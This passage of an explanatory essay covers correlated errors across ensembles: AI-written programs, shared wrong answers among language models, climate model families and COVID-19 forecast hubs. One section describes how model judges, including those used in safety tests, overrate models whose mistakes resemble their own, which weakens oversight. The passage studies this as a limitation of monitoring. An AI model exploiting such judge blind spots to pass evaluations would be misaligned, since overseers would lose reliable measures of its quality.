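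On a million inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Using a different programming language often made no difference. Of the 146 pairs in which the programs were written in different languages and both failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, and a majority vote of three programs failed on 131. About two thirds of the possible triples never failed. The rest failed on 416 inputs on average and at most 419, which suggests that a single mistake caused nearly all of these failures. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. For a long, flat triangle, this circle is larger than necessary,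 because a smaller circle, with the longest side as its diameter, contains all three points.

Ron and colleagues attribute most of the shared failures to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation fits some of the rarer failures, in which the specification left open how to measure an angle. It fits the failures involving circles less well, because the requirement was clear and the programs got the geometry wrong, much as the students had with straight lines. The models were also trained on overlapping text, which may have included the same faulty formula.

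The four experiments gave these average numbers of failures per million inputs. The figure for a majority of three in Hong Kong is the corrected one.

| Experiment | Programs | Single program | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson, students | 27 | 700 | 40 |
| NASA four-university project, students | 20 | 6,000 | 200 |
| Cai and colleagues, students | 34 | 1,390 | 3 |
| Ron and colleagues, AI agents | 48 | 387 | 131 |

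The first and last rows are the easiest to compare because their programs were written from the same specification. Voting reduced failures about 17-fold for the students' programs and threefold for the AI agents' programs, although the agents' programs were better individually. None of the 11 accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex agent failed, so any one of them would have done better than an average triple. But nobody could have known that beforehand, and each combination of model and language ran only once, on a single problem.

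### How often AI models give the same wrong answer

Researchers can read a faulty program line by line, but with AI models they usually have only the answers to compare. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. Hugging Face's leaderboard supplied 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's HELM supplied 71 models and 14,042 questions. For every pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions both got wrong.

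The models agreed 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second, compared with the 13% and 33% expected if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. In a third test, 20 models rated how well job applicants' CVs matched job descriptions, and their ratings were compared with the researchers' own ratings. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the errors had a correlation of about 0.65. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only about one and a half independent ones.

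In a regression that separated these influences, pairs from the same developer in the Hugging Face data agreed 6.6 percentage points more often than other pairs, and pairs with the same base architecture agreed 7.6 points more often. On HELM, a shared developer added only 2.2 points. Accuracy mattered more there, and two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often. Models from different companies may also not be independent. One model from Google and one from Writer chose the same option on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

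Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a different measure and also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Two accurate models often agree simply because both are right, so their measure, CAPA, subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

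Suppose two models each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were unrelated and spread evenly over the wrong options, they would agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3/3, or 52%, of the questions. If they actually agree on 76%, CAPA is 0.24/0.48 = 0.5. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more than they would by chance, and 1 means they agree completely. The full version uses the probability each model gives every option, so it also reflects how confident the models are.

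Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. On both benchmarks, similarity rose strongly with accuracy. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and a different architecture didn't seem enough to avoid it. Models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so the researchers doubted that difficulty explained the trend.

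In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) suggest that difficulty may matter much more. They reanalysed answers from the same two leaderboards with a statistical model that estimates how hard each question is. Most of the excess agreement disappeared and some correlations became slightly negative, so the models may be closer to independent than the earlier studies suggested. But they also showed how their method can hide real similarity. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, they found almost no excess correlation, and it appeared only as they added models from other companies. The method infers a question's difficulty from how many models fail on it, so if every model has the same gap, the method attributes their shared failures to difficulty.

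Joint failures do the same harm to someone who relies on several models, whatever the cause. Knight and Leveson had made the same point about programs in operation. But the cause matters for the remedy. If a question is hard for any conceivable model, buying a second model from another company won't help. If the models fail because their developers used similar training data, a model trained on different data might help.

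*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) tested 12 models on a set of common-sense traps. The five pairs with the most similar failures all came from a cluster of weaker models, while Claude Opus 4.7 belonged to all five of the least similar pairs. This is only weak evidence against the trend that Kim and Goel found, in which stronger models fail more alike. The measure divides the failures that two models share by all the failures of either, so a model that seldom fails will score low against one that often does.

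Models can also share errors in numerical estimates. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that the errors of 15 small models had a correlation of 0.83 on one set of questions. Averaging the models did not reduce their shared bias, whereas it would have shrunk independent errors almost fourfold. Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than others, so choosing models from different families would not have helped. Mistakes in the answer key can also make errors look shared, because good models will all appear wrong on the same items. An audit flagged 5.5% of the items as possible answer-key mistakes, but removing them changed the models' average error on each item by only about 5%.

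### When one model judges another

Developers often use one language model to grade the answers of another, including in safety tests. If the judge would have made the same mistake, it marks the wrong answer as right. Kim and colleagues simulated this by treating one model's answers as the answer key. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer or family. It also underrated more accurate models, because it couldn't give credit for correct answers to questions it had got wrong.

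Goel and colleagues used nine models as judges to grade the free-text answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions, without access to the correct answers. The more similar a model's mistakes were to the judge's, the higher the judge scored it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation reflects real quality, because better models resemble good judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. In one case, a large Qwen model from Alibaba rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model from Meta 67% correct. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

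Choosing a judge from another company is therefore not enough. Kim and colleagues recommend testing each combination of judge and model on questions with known answers to measure how much the judge overrates that model. The overrating cannot be corrected when the answers are unknown, which is when people most want to use a judge.

Differences between models also help in training. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on answers from weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The stronger model improved more when its initial mistakes differed from the weaker model's. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, but it shrank to −0.35 once they controlled for the difference in accuracy. These results are all correlations. Nobody has yet found a way to make a model less similar to others without also changing its ability, so it isn't certain that similarity itself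 causes the effects.

### Which forecasters are worth combining

Forecasters routinely average their predictions, so forecasting is a natural use for several models at once. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of three AI models had a correlation of 0.77. The three therefore count as only about 1.2 independent forecasters.

Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues at the company Mantic Technologies asked which models are worth adding to a forecasting team in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026). They used 113 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether the messaging company Discord would announce plans to sell shares. Their five forecasters were Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b with extra training in forecasting. On their scale, answering 50% to every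 question scores 0 points and perfect foresight scores 100.

They allowed five forecasts per question and at most three from any one model, which leaves 101 possible teams, and scored them all. The best team took two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. To see how much each member mattered, they removed it and found the best team without it:

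- Without Grok 4, the score fell by about 1.7 points.
- Without the specially trained model, it fell by about 0.6 points.
- Without GPT-5 or without Gemini 3 Pro, it fell by less than 0.1 points, because either could largely replace the other.

Grok 4 was the third-best forecaster on its own, but it was the hardest to replace because its predictions differed most from those of the other widely used models, while its accuracy was similar to theirs. Mixing GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro gained at most 0.6 points over the better of the two, and adding the specially trained model gained about 2.7 points.

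Krogh and Vedelsby's identity predicts this pattern when the members are about equally good. The exact figures are less certain. Aitchison and colleagues used the same 113 questions to choose the best of 101 teams and to measure its advantage, so some of that advantage is probably luck. They gave no confidence intervals, and described the ranking of the members as more reliable than the sizes of the differences between them. A test on new questions would show whether the same team still wins.

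A larger difference in accuracy can outweigh the benefit of diversity. Kim and colleagues simulated a labour market in which companies used language models to rank job applicants. The companies hired the best applicants most reliably when each used one of the latest models, even though these models made more similar errors than a random selection would have. If 20 companies each interviewed a random quarter of the applicants, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each company used a randomly chosen language model to select its quarter, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for any of the jobs, but adding more companies with more models did little to improve the others' chances of an interview.

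Differences in information may matter as much as differences between models. Aitchison and colleagues collected the evidence for each question in advance and supplied it in a fixed prompt, so a fact missing from the search results could be missing from every forecast. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes an experiment in which giving each forecaster different evidence prevented herding and led to more substantial revisions than giving them all the same evidence. It also reports that discussion improved accuracy in groups of different models but not in groups of copies of one model.

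### What an answer key leaves out

All of these studies count errors by comparing answers with a trusted reference. Knight and Leveson acknowledged that their 27 programs and the reference program might all contain the same fault. They thought this very unlikely and pointed out that it would have strengthened their conclusion, since the true number of coincident failures would be even higher. But a shared omission is this kind of fault, and their experiment would have counted the resulting wrong answers as correct.

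The specification also limits what the test can detect. If a new kind of missile produced radar echoes that met none of the 15 launch conditions, every program that followed the specification would leave the interceptor on the ground, and the test would score them all as correct. Multiple-choice questions are even more limited, because the right answer is already among the options and a model never has to generate a possibility that nobody has listed. Forecasting questions are somewhat better, since the answers aren't known when the forecasters begin, but someone still has to think of an event before asking about it.

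High correlations in these tests are still informative, because models that fail on the same ordinary questions are unlikely to do better on a process that all their developers overlooked.

Researchers could test for omissions more directly by removing a known requirement from the specification and seeing whether any team notices. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier project that came close to this. C. V. Ramamoorthy and his colleagues produced two independent specifications in a formal language and checked mathematically whether they were consistent before anyone wrote a program. The researchers found and repaired faults this way. The check could expose a requirement missing from one specification as a contradiction, but it could not detect a requirement missing from both.

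## Climate models: how many independent models there are

Knight and Leveson told their programmers not to discuss the project with one another, but climate modellers have no such rule. According to Abramowitz and colleagues, modelling groups share literature, ideas for representing processes, test data and sometimes sections of code. Their models are still the main source of projections of future warming, and users commonly treat agreement among them as a sign of reliability.

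### How the comparison project gathers its models

Since 1995, the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) has set common experiments for models that link the atmosphere, ocean, land and sea ice. Any group that follows the guidelines can contribute. The fifth round, CMIP5, had about 40 named models, and the sixth, CMIP6, has more than 60. Merrifield, Brunner and colleagues (2023) write in *Climate model Selection by Independence, Performance, and Spread (ClimSIPS v1.0.1)* that some contributors run long-established, well-funded programmes, while others have just enough computing power to run a version of an existing model. Centres often submit several versions of one model under different names, and some models have a single run while others have 50.

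CMIP is an ensemble of opportunity, made up of the models that research groups choose to submit, and the number of model names in it doesn't show how many distinct approaches it contains. In a designed sample, each model would take a distinct but plausible approach and contribute the same number of runs.

### Family resemblances in output and in code

In *Climate model genealogy*, Masson and Knutti (2011) grouped climate models by how their simulated temperature or rainfall varied over space and time. They used control simulations, in which greenhouse gases and other outside influences stay fixed. Models from the same institution resembled each other strongly, and so did successive versions of one model and models that shared a version of the same atmospheric component. Masson and Knutti concluded that it was not justified to assume the models were independent.

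This approach can reveal undocumented relationships between models, but models can resemble each other for other reasons. Abramowitz and colleagues point out that two models may produce similar results through different mechanisms, or because both are close to the observations.

The alternative is to trace where the models came from. In a 2018 study that Abramowitz and colleagues describe, Julien Boé counted the components that models share. Even one identical atmosphere, ocean, land or sea-ice component made two models' results measurably more alike. But Boé had to use version numbers to decide which components were identical, and centres probably don't number their versions consistently.

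Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2023) went further back and drew a family tree of 167 models from 38 centres. They sorted the models into 14 families, according to a summary by the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2024), a Canadian climate service. Stanley (2023), in *Family trees clarify relationships among climate models*, counts 12 main ones. The number depends partly on where the tree is divided. The two largest families descend from an American model and from a European weather-forecasting model. These share an ancestor, but Kuma and his co-authors separated them because they split in the 1980s. The three largest families made up 52% of CMIP5 and about 70% of CMIP6.

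This concentration affects estimates of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. When Kuma and his co-authors weighted the CMIP6 models by ancestry or family instead of counting every run equally, the average sensitivity fell by about 0.25°C. The difference was negligible for CMIP5.

Related models didn't always behave alike. The six CMIP6 models descended from the British Hadley Centre's atmosphere model responded very similarly to warming, and their sensitivity was above average. But the two largest families, with 17 and 14 models, each had a wide spread of sensitivities. One reason is that each centre tunes the parameters of a shared component to suit the rest of its own model. Shared code is therefore a reason to suspect shared errors, but it doesn't show how much the models' errors overlap.

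### One family, one vote

Merrifield and colleagues built on an existing method that weights models by independence and performance. To measure independence, they needed quantities that are similar in related models and different in unrelated ones. They chose near-surface air temperature and sea-level pressure, averaged over 1905–2005 because a century-long average removes most chance fluctuations. They compared absolute values rather than changes over time, since modelling centres have rarely tuned their models to match absolute values. They then excluded areas where different models hardly differ and areas where repeated runs of one model differ most.

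For every pair of runs, they calculated the typical (root-mean-square) difference in temperature, T, and in pressure, P, over the remaining areas. They divided each by its average across the ensemble and took the mean of the two:

distance = ½ (T / average T + P / average P)

Repeated runs of the same model were about 0.05 apart, and two related Russian models were 0.32 apart. Merrifield and colleagues counted models as a family if they were all closer to each other than to any model outside the group and if the median distance within the group was below 0.56. They acknowledged that this threshold was subjective. They chose it to keep most of CMIP6 from merging into one family, and they checked the resulting groups against the models' documentation.

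The check supported most of the groupings. Five models from British, South Korean and Australian centres formed a family, and all five use the same version of the UK Met Office's atmospheric model. A sixth model, also Australian, uses an older version and fell outside the family. Two Japanese models differed from each other more than most unrelated pairs did, even though they share the name MIROC and an atmospheric component.

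The 37 CMIP6 models in the study formed 19 independent groups, and the 29 CMIP5 models formed 20. CMIP6 therefore had eight more models but one fewer group.

Merrifield and colleagues corrected for this by counting each family of related models once. They drew one model at random from each family, added the models that had no relatives, and recorded the distribution of sensitivities. They repeated the draw 10,000 times and averaged the results.

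| Climate sensitivity in CMIP6 | One vote per model | One vote per family |
|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 3.0°C | 2.85°C |
| Median | 3.87°C | 3.44°C |
| 75th percentile | 4.72°C | 4.29°C |
| 95th percentile | 5.45°C | 5.4°C |

The median sensitivity fell by 0.43°C in CMIP6 and by 0.11°C in CMIP5, which shrank the gap between the two medians by more than 60%. Much of the apparent rise in sensitivity came from counting high-sensitivity models and their relatives separately. The top of the range hardly changed, because at least two of the 19 groups have a sensitivity above 5°C.

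The correction removes double counting, but it doesn't show that 3.44°C is closer to the truth. Merrifield and colleagues state that giving a model less influence in this way is not a judgment of its quality. Also, 19 is not the effective number of models, which would be only 1.9 if the groups' errors had a correlation of 0.5.

The method measures performance separately, as a model's distance from observations. Early versions used the same variables to judge independence and performance, which raised the concern that models converging on the truth would look dependent and be given less weight. Merrifield and colleagues therefore use different variables for each. Their program picks small sets of models for European studies, and the user decides how much independence, performance and spread count.

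A climate model's past performance is a weak guide to its future accuracy. Reifen and Toumi (2009) tested 17 models and found that those with smaller errors in one period did not, on average, keep that advantage in the next. No subset predicted significantly better than the whole ensemble. Abramowitz and colleagues cite later work in which models chosen by performance alone sometimes gave a worse average than models chosen at random.

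### A trend that almost no model reproduces

Weighting can't remove an error that all the models share, because a weighted average with weights of zero or more can't lie outside the range of the individual results. If every model simulates warming where the ocean has cooled, every weighted average will show warming too.

Between 1979 and 2014, the southeastern tropical Pacific and the Pacific part of the Southern Ocean cooled, and the contrast between the warm west and cool east of the tropical Pacific grew. Most climate models instead simulate warming across the whole tropical Pacific and a weaker contrast. In *Km-scale coupled simulation and model–observation SST trend discrepancy*, Kang, Putrasahan and colleagues (2026) examined 714 model runs, 100 of them from a single model. Fewer than ten matched the cooling in both regions, even when compared with the observational records that were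 easier to match.

The mismatch affects projections for other regions. In *A Climate Change Signal in the Tropical Pacific* (Aronsohn, 2025), the climate scientist Richard Seager explains that when the cold tongue does not warm, southwestern North America and East Africa become drier and the Atlantic gets more tropical cyclones. Seager says the mismatch has lasted 27 years and grown, although many scientists expected the Pacific's natural swings to reverse the trend.

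Natural swings may still explain part of it. Seager and two colleagues separated the observed changes into a pattern that oscillates and one that has grown steadily since the mid-1950s, and attribute the steady growth to carbon dioxide. Rugenstein, Dhame and colleagues (2023) found that no model reproduced the long-term trend, and many could not reproduce the decade-to-decade swings either.

When models don't match observations, a missing process is only one possible cause. Simpson, Shaw and colleagues (2025), in *Confronting Earth System Model trends with observations*, list others, including errors in the measurements, in the pollution and other influences supplied to the models, and in the method of comparison. Their review covers 27 observed or simulated trends. Models reproduce the direction and size of ten, and only the direction of seven. Six are clear mismatches, including the tropical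 Pacific and the Southern Ocean, and four are uncertain. Two of the ten successes, the widening of the tropics and the decline of extreme winter cold, had looked like failures until researchers used better data and methods.

There is no settled explanation for the models' error in the tropical Pacific warming pattern. *Subsurface Cooling and Sea Surface Temperature Pattern Formation Over the Equatorial Pacific* attributes it to models misrepresenting how winds cool the water below the surface, how that water is linked to the surface, or both. *North Atlantic influence reconciling model-observation discrepancy in the tropical Pacific warming pattern* proposes a cause in the North Atlantic. Meltwater from Antarctica is another possible cause, and conventional models leave it out.

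The models may also be right about the more distant future. Rodgers, Jun and colleagues argue from evidence of ancient climates that the contrast between west and east will probably weaken under strong, sustained warming. *Researchers Identify Three Phases of Climate Change in the Tropical Pacific*, from the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology, describes experiments in which the region first warms more slowly than its surroundings and the east overtakes the west only later. If so, the models are wrong about the coming decades, which matter most to anyone planning for drought now.

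### Ways to build a model that differs

Of the ways to vary a model, changing its parameters alters it least. Masson and Knutti included a set of such runs, which grouped separately from the structurally different models. In CMIP6, a Canadian model supplied two sets of 25 runs that differ in how the model transfers the force of the wind between its grids. Merrifield and colleagues could tell the two sets apart but still classed them as one model. As with the ice shelves, changing parameter values cannot add a process that the model lacks.

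Replacing a component can change a model enough to put it outside its family. Merrifield and colleagues placed two models from GFDL, an American laboratory, in one family; the two differ only in their oceans. A third GFDL model, with a newer atmosphere, fell outside that family. Their measure may exaggerate the atmosphere's importance, because it compares only air temperature and pressure.

Replacing part of a model can also help to locate an error. In *Century-long kilometre-scale Ocean eddy-rich global climate simulation*, Ghosh, Cheedela and colleagues (2026) ran IFS-FESOM, which joins a European weather-forecasting model to a separate ocean model. They then ran the atmosphere with observed sea temperatures instead of the simulated ocean. A spurious double band of tropical rain became much weaker, so errors in the simulated ocean had been amplifying it. The model also had errors in how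 clouds off the western coasts of the Americas and southern Africa affect sunlight and heat. These hardly changed, which suggests that they come mainly from the atmospheric model.

The most promising result on the Pacific has come from a model with a much finer grid. Conventional models divide the ocean into cells roughly 100 kilometres across. Ocean eddies, swirling currents a few tens of kilometres wide, are too small for such a grid, so the models approximate their effects with formulas. Kang and colleagues ran a model called ICON with a grid of 5 kilometres in the ocean and 10 in the atmosphere, and it reproduced the cooling in both regions.

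In their simulation, the winds over the Southern Ocean strengthen and the eddies carry less heat towards Antarctica. Currents take the excess heat to other oceans, so the Pacific part of the Southern Ocean cools. This strengthens the winds blowing towards the equator, which cool the sea off Chile and Peru by evaporation. More low cloud then forms over the cooler water and reflects more sunlight, which cools the water further. Conventional models don't simulate the eddies directly, and in most of them the clouds respond too weakly to pass the cooling on.

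If this explanation is right, the conventional models shared an omission that 714 runs could not make up for. But Kang and colleagues had only one historical run, and they say they can't yet confirm that ICON truly differs from the older models. ICON's cloud response is still 33% weaker than observed, and its equatorial Pacific is too cold. They also haven't isolated what starts the cooling. They next plan to find out which features of ICON account for the improvement, according to the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *New Generation of Climate Models Sheds First Light on Long-Standing Pacific Puzzle*.

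Other models with finer grids have done less well. Dhame, Olonscheck and Rugenstein (2024), in *No consistent improvement in tropical Pacific sea*, found no consistent improvement in the equatorial trend. Kang and colleagues suggest that some of the finer grids were still too coarse for Southern Ocean eddies. According to *Remote Influences of Land Surface Temperature* (2026), another recent model, CM4X, also generally fails to reproduce the Pacific trends, and only a few of its ten runs show cooling in the southeast.

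IFS-FESOM, whose atmosphere has a 9-kilometre grid, shows how an improved model can keep old errors. *Three decades of simulating global temperature patterns with coupled global climate models* (Brunner, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) found that it reproduces the pattern of surface temperature better than the best CMIP6 models. Ghosh and colleagues put its overall error nearly 25% below the CMIP6 average. It still has the double rain band, and parts of the Southern Ocean are up to 2.5°C too warm, an error that also appears in the CMIP6 average. Many of its temperature errors over land also occurred in earlier versions of the same atmospheric model.

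A good overall match can also hide errors. In IFS-FESOM, the far north is too cold and the far south too warm. These errors roughly cancel, so the global average stays close to observations. *Assessing Earth's Energy Imbalance Trend in the Early 21st Century* (2026) describes a run of another high-resolution model that matched the observed trend in the planet's energy balance because large gaps opened in the simulated Antarctic sea ice. Those gaps do not appear in observations.

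Models that learn partly from data might make different mistakes, because they depend less on formulas borrowed from older models. NeuralGCM, which Google researchers and their colleagues presented in 2024, calculates the large-scale movement of air from physical equations and uses neural networks for smaller processes such as cloud formation. It can't be used to settle the Pacific question, because users have to supply the sea temperatures. Its developers reported that it does not extrapolate to climates very different from today's. Many such models learn from the same reconstruction of past weather, ERA5, so they may share a new set of errors.

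### What agreement proves

The biologist Richard Levins made the classic case for comparing models in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966). Every model simplifies, so a single model's result may come from its simplifications rather than from nature. Levins proposed studying a problem with several models that simplify in different ways. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", and called a result on which all the models agreed a robust theorem.

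Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that agreement among models guarantees a result only if one of the models is known to be true. If all of them are false, they may agree because of something they have in common. Orzack and Sober also questioned what it means to call models independent when they share assumptions.

Levins replied that the shared assumptions can have evidence of their own. If the shared core, C, gives the same result with each of the varying parts, V₁, V₂ and so on, and those parts cover all the reasonable alternatives, then the result follows from C. This is a good defence of robust results, but it doesn't address omissions that all the models share. If every model lacks ocean eddies, their absence is part of C, and varying the other parts won't reveal it.

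In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), the philosopher of science Wendy Parker examined what agreement among climate models shows about their predictions. Agreement would show that a prediction is probably true if at least one model in the ensemble were likely to be right about it. Parker found that neither the models' past performance nor the way scientists had assembled the ensembles supported that premise. She concluded that the arguments she examined did not show that agreement among the models of the time made a prediction likely to be true or justified significantly more confidence in it.

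The Pacific trend supports Parker's caution, but other predictions on which models agreed have been much more accurate. According to Simpson and colleagues, even the coarse models of the 1970s and 1980s correctly predicted the rise in global temperature, the stronger warming of the Arctic and the faster warming of land. Strong independent evidence shows that greenhouse gases trap heat, so in Levins's terms the core of those predictions was well supported. The Pacific trend also depends on how eddies, winds and clouds interact, and the models share approximations of these interactions that have much less evidence behind them.

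### Many models or a few better ones

Some climate scientists think the field already spreads its effort too thinly. In 2019, Tim Palmer and Bjorn Stevens, one of Kang's co-authors, called on countries to pool staff, money and computing power to build much finer models. If each national centre can afford only a coarse model, the field gets dozens of models that all lack eddies.

On about 300 nodes of a German supercomputer, the climate model IFS-FESOM simulates roughly one year per day. Its preparatory run, control run, historical run and projection to 2050 cover about 250 simulated years, which take more than eight months to compute at that rate. Ghosh and colleagues discovered late that they had started the main simulations with snow only about a tenth as deep as it should have been, which made Antarctica too warm, but starting again would have taken too much computing time.

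If modellers pooled everything in one model, nobody could tell which of its results depended on its particular design. Kang and colleagues expect kilometre-scale models to disagree with one another, as coarser ones do. The European project behind ICON and IFS-FESOM runs several such models under the same protocol so that researchers can compare them.

The evidence from CMIP6 favours a few computationally demanding models with different designs over more variants of the existing ones. The eight additional models in Merrifield and colleagues' sample added no independent groups, whereas a single ICON run suggested a mechanism that conventional models could not simulate directly. Researchers could use a second kilometre-scale model, with a different atmosphere and ocean, to test whether the eddies cause the Pacific cooling. They would probably learn more from it than from another relative of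 the Hadley Centre model.

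## Epidemic forecasts: whether mixed ensembles do better

Epidemic forecasters, unlike climate modellers, usually find out within weeks whether they were right. Researchers can use public collections of their forecasts to measure how much the models' errors overlap and whether a different mixture of models would have done better. Two studies from 2026 use such collections and reach opposite conclusions about diversity.

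### How a forecast hub collects and combines models

In a forecast hub, many teams forecast the same numbers in the same format every week. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub in April 2020. By May 2022 it held forecasts from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. The organisers did not restrict the data or code that teams used, so the hub was an ensemble of opportunity, like the climate collections.

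Teams forecast reported cases, hospital admissions and deaths, mostly for one to four weeks ahead. For each place and week, they submitted quantiles, which are values that the outcome should fall below with a stated probability. The 50% quantile is a team's central forecast. The 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles mark the ends of a range that should contain the outcome 95% of the time. The hub combined the case forecasts by taking the median of all the teams' values at each quantile level. It also published a baseline forecast, which repeats the latest weekly count for the next four weeks.

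In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) scored the hub's forecasts of US deaths from April 2020 to October 2021. The ensemble's average error was 34% below the baseline's. The ensemble gave the single best forecast for a given place and week less often than any other model, but it was the only model that ranked in the top half more than three quarters of the time.

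### Many models in a few families

Dudley and Eisenberg (2026), in *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, think the hub should have done much better. They point out that the ensemble's error was 0.66 of the baseline's, only slightly lower than the best single model's 0.67. This comparison is a little harsh, because nobody knew in April 2020 which model would turn out best. Someone picking a model then could have expected an error of about 0.87 of the baseline's, the median for the models that Cramer and colleagues evaluated.

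Dudley and Eisenberg's main evidence is the correlation between different models' errors. For models that had forecast US cases one week ahead, they subtracted the reported number from each forecast and correlated the errors of every pair. The average correlation was about 0.60. When they sorted the models into three clusters, the average within a cluster was 0.82, and with four clusters it was 0.91. Many pairs had correlations above 0.95. They conclude that the hub contained a few families of models rather than dozens of independent models.

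The correlations within clusters are less striking than they look, because grouping models by similarity always raises them. The pairs of models also overlapped in different periods, which produced some odd results. For example, one model's errors correlated positively with a second model's and negatively with a third's, although the second and third were strongly correlated with each other. The overall average correlation is more reliable, but it too comes from a selected group of models.

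The models' errors are likely to be highly correlated. Dudley and Eisenberg note that most teams used the same counts of cases, admissions and deaths, and only a few added data such as mobility or wastewater. The models also tended to miss the same events. Cramer and colleagues found that death forecasts were generally too low while deaths were rising and too high while they were falling. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* reports the same pattern for cases.

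Most of the case models left out changes in people's behaviour. Only three of the 26 models in that evaluation assumed that social distancing and similar habits would change during the forecast period. Only one of those three was among the six models that beat the baseline both nationally and at state level, so including behaviour change did not guarantee success.

### What the correlation costs

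To show how much a hub loses through correlated errors, Dudley and Eisenberg imagine 28 unbiased models, each with an error of 0.95 relative to the baseline. If the errors were independent, the ensemble's error would be about 0.18, an 82% improvement on the baseline. Dudley and Eisenberg mistakenly divide 0.95 by 28 and get about 0.03, a 97% improvement. Averaging 28 independent errors divides their variance by 28, but it divides the typical size of the error only by the square root of 28, which is about 5.3.

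The correction leaves their argument standing, since 0.18 is still far below the 0.66 that the hub achieved. It also makes the theory fit the record better. The formula for correlated errors gives these typical errors for an average of equally good, unbiased models:

| Number of models | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 71% | 89% |
| 4 | 50% | 84% |
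| 8 | 35% | 81% |
| 28 | 19% | 78% |

At a correlation of 0.60, an ensemble of 28 models should have an error about 0.78 times that of a typical member. The hub's actual ratio was 0.66/0.87, or about 0.76.

That agreement is partly luck, because the correlation comes from forecasts of cases, while 0.66 and 0.87 come from Cramer and colleagues' evaluation of forecasts of deaths. Deaths are easier to forecast, since a rise in cases gives some warning of them. Most of the models in that evaluation beat the baseline on deaths, but *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting* found that only seven of 22 teams did so on cases at state level.

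A proper test would need the correlation and the accuracy for the same target. For the death forecasts, a ratio of 0.76 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56 if the models were equally good and shared no bias, though the second condition is doubtful. The 28 models in the evaluation include the ensemble itself and the baseline, but removing these two does not change the median error or noticeably change the prediction.

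Dudley and Eisenberg propose that hubs publish how much each model improves the ensemble, alongside its own accuracy, and reward teams for independent contributions. Modellers could train a model to avoid the ensemble's existing errors, or combine similar models into one forecast before adding it to the rest, much as climate researchers have given each family of models equal weight. Dudley and Eisenberg say that climate science already designs its ensembles for diversity, but the review they cite, by Abramowitz and colleagues, describes collections that nobody designed. Dudley and Eisenberg also did not build an ensemble of the kind they recommend, so their paper shows the harm from correlated errors but does not test the remedy.

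### Recombining the European models

Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, came closer to such a test. They used the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected weekly forecasts for 32 countries, and chose five countries with many participating teams: Germany, Poland, the Czech Republic, the United Kingdom and France. They built ensembles of every possible size and membership from the forecasts of cases and deaths made between March 2021 and March 2022, leaving out models and combinations that were unavailable for more than half the period. They then scored each ensemble against an ensemble of all the models.

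Larger ensembles were more accurate on average, but most of the gain came by the fourth model. After that, accuracy levelled off or improved slowly. Results also varied less among larger ensembles, so it mattered less which models an organiser had.

Becker and colleagues examined diversity by sorting the models into three types. Mechanistic models simulate how infection spreads, statistical models extrapolate patterns in the data, and semi-mechanistic models do some of both. Ensembles that mixed types did not clearly outperform single-type ensembles, especially once they had more than two members. The researchers also measured how far apart the members' forecasts were and found no clear relationship between that distance and accuracy. They advise organisers to collect about four to six models and take the unweighted median of their forecasts.

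The levelling-off after four models agrees well with Dudley and Eisenberg's correlation. In the table, going from one model to four at a correlation of 0.60 gives nearly three quarters of the maximum improvement possible from averaging. If the European models had made independent errors, doubling the number from four to eight would have cut the error by another 29%, and the benefit would have been easy to see.

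An older study of American hubs allows a more exact comparison. In *Optimizing Disease Outbreak Forecast Ensembles*, Fox, Kim and colleagues (2024) tried every combination of models for several measures of influenza and COVID-19. Every ensemble of more than three models beat the baseline. For influenza admissions, enlarging an ensemble from four models to seven improved the average score by 2%. The formula predicts an improvement of about 3% if the models' errors have a correlation of 0.60, and 24% if the errors are independent. This is only a rough check, because the formula describes averages and Fox and colleagues used medians, but it is enough to distinguish 3% from 24%.

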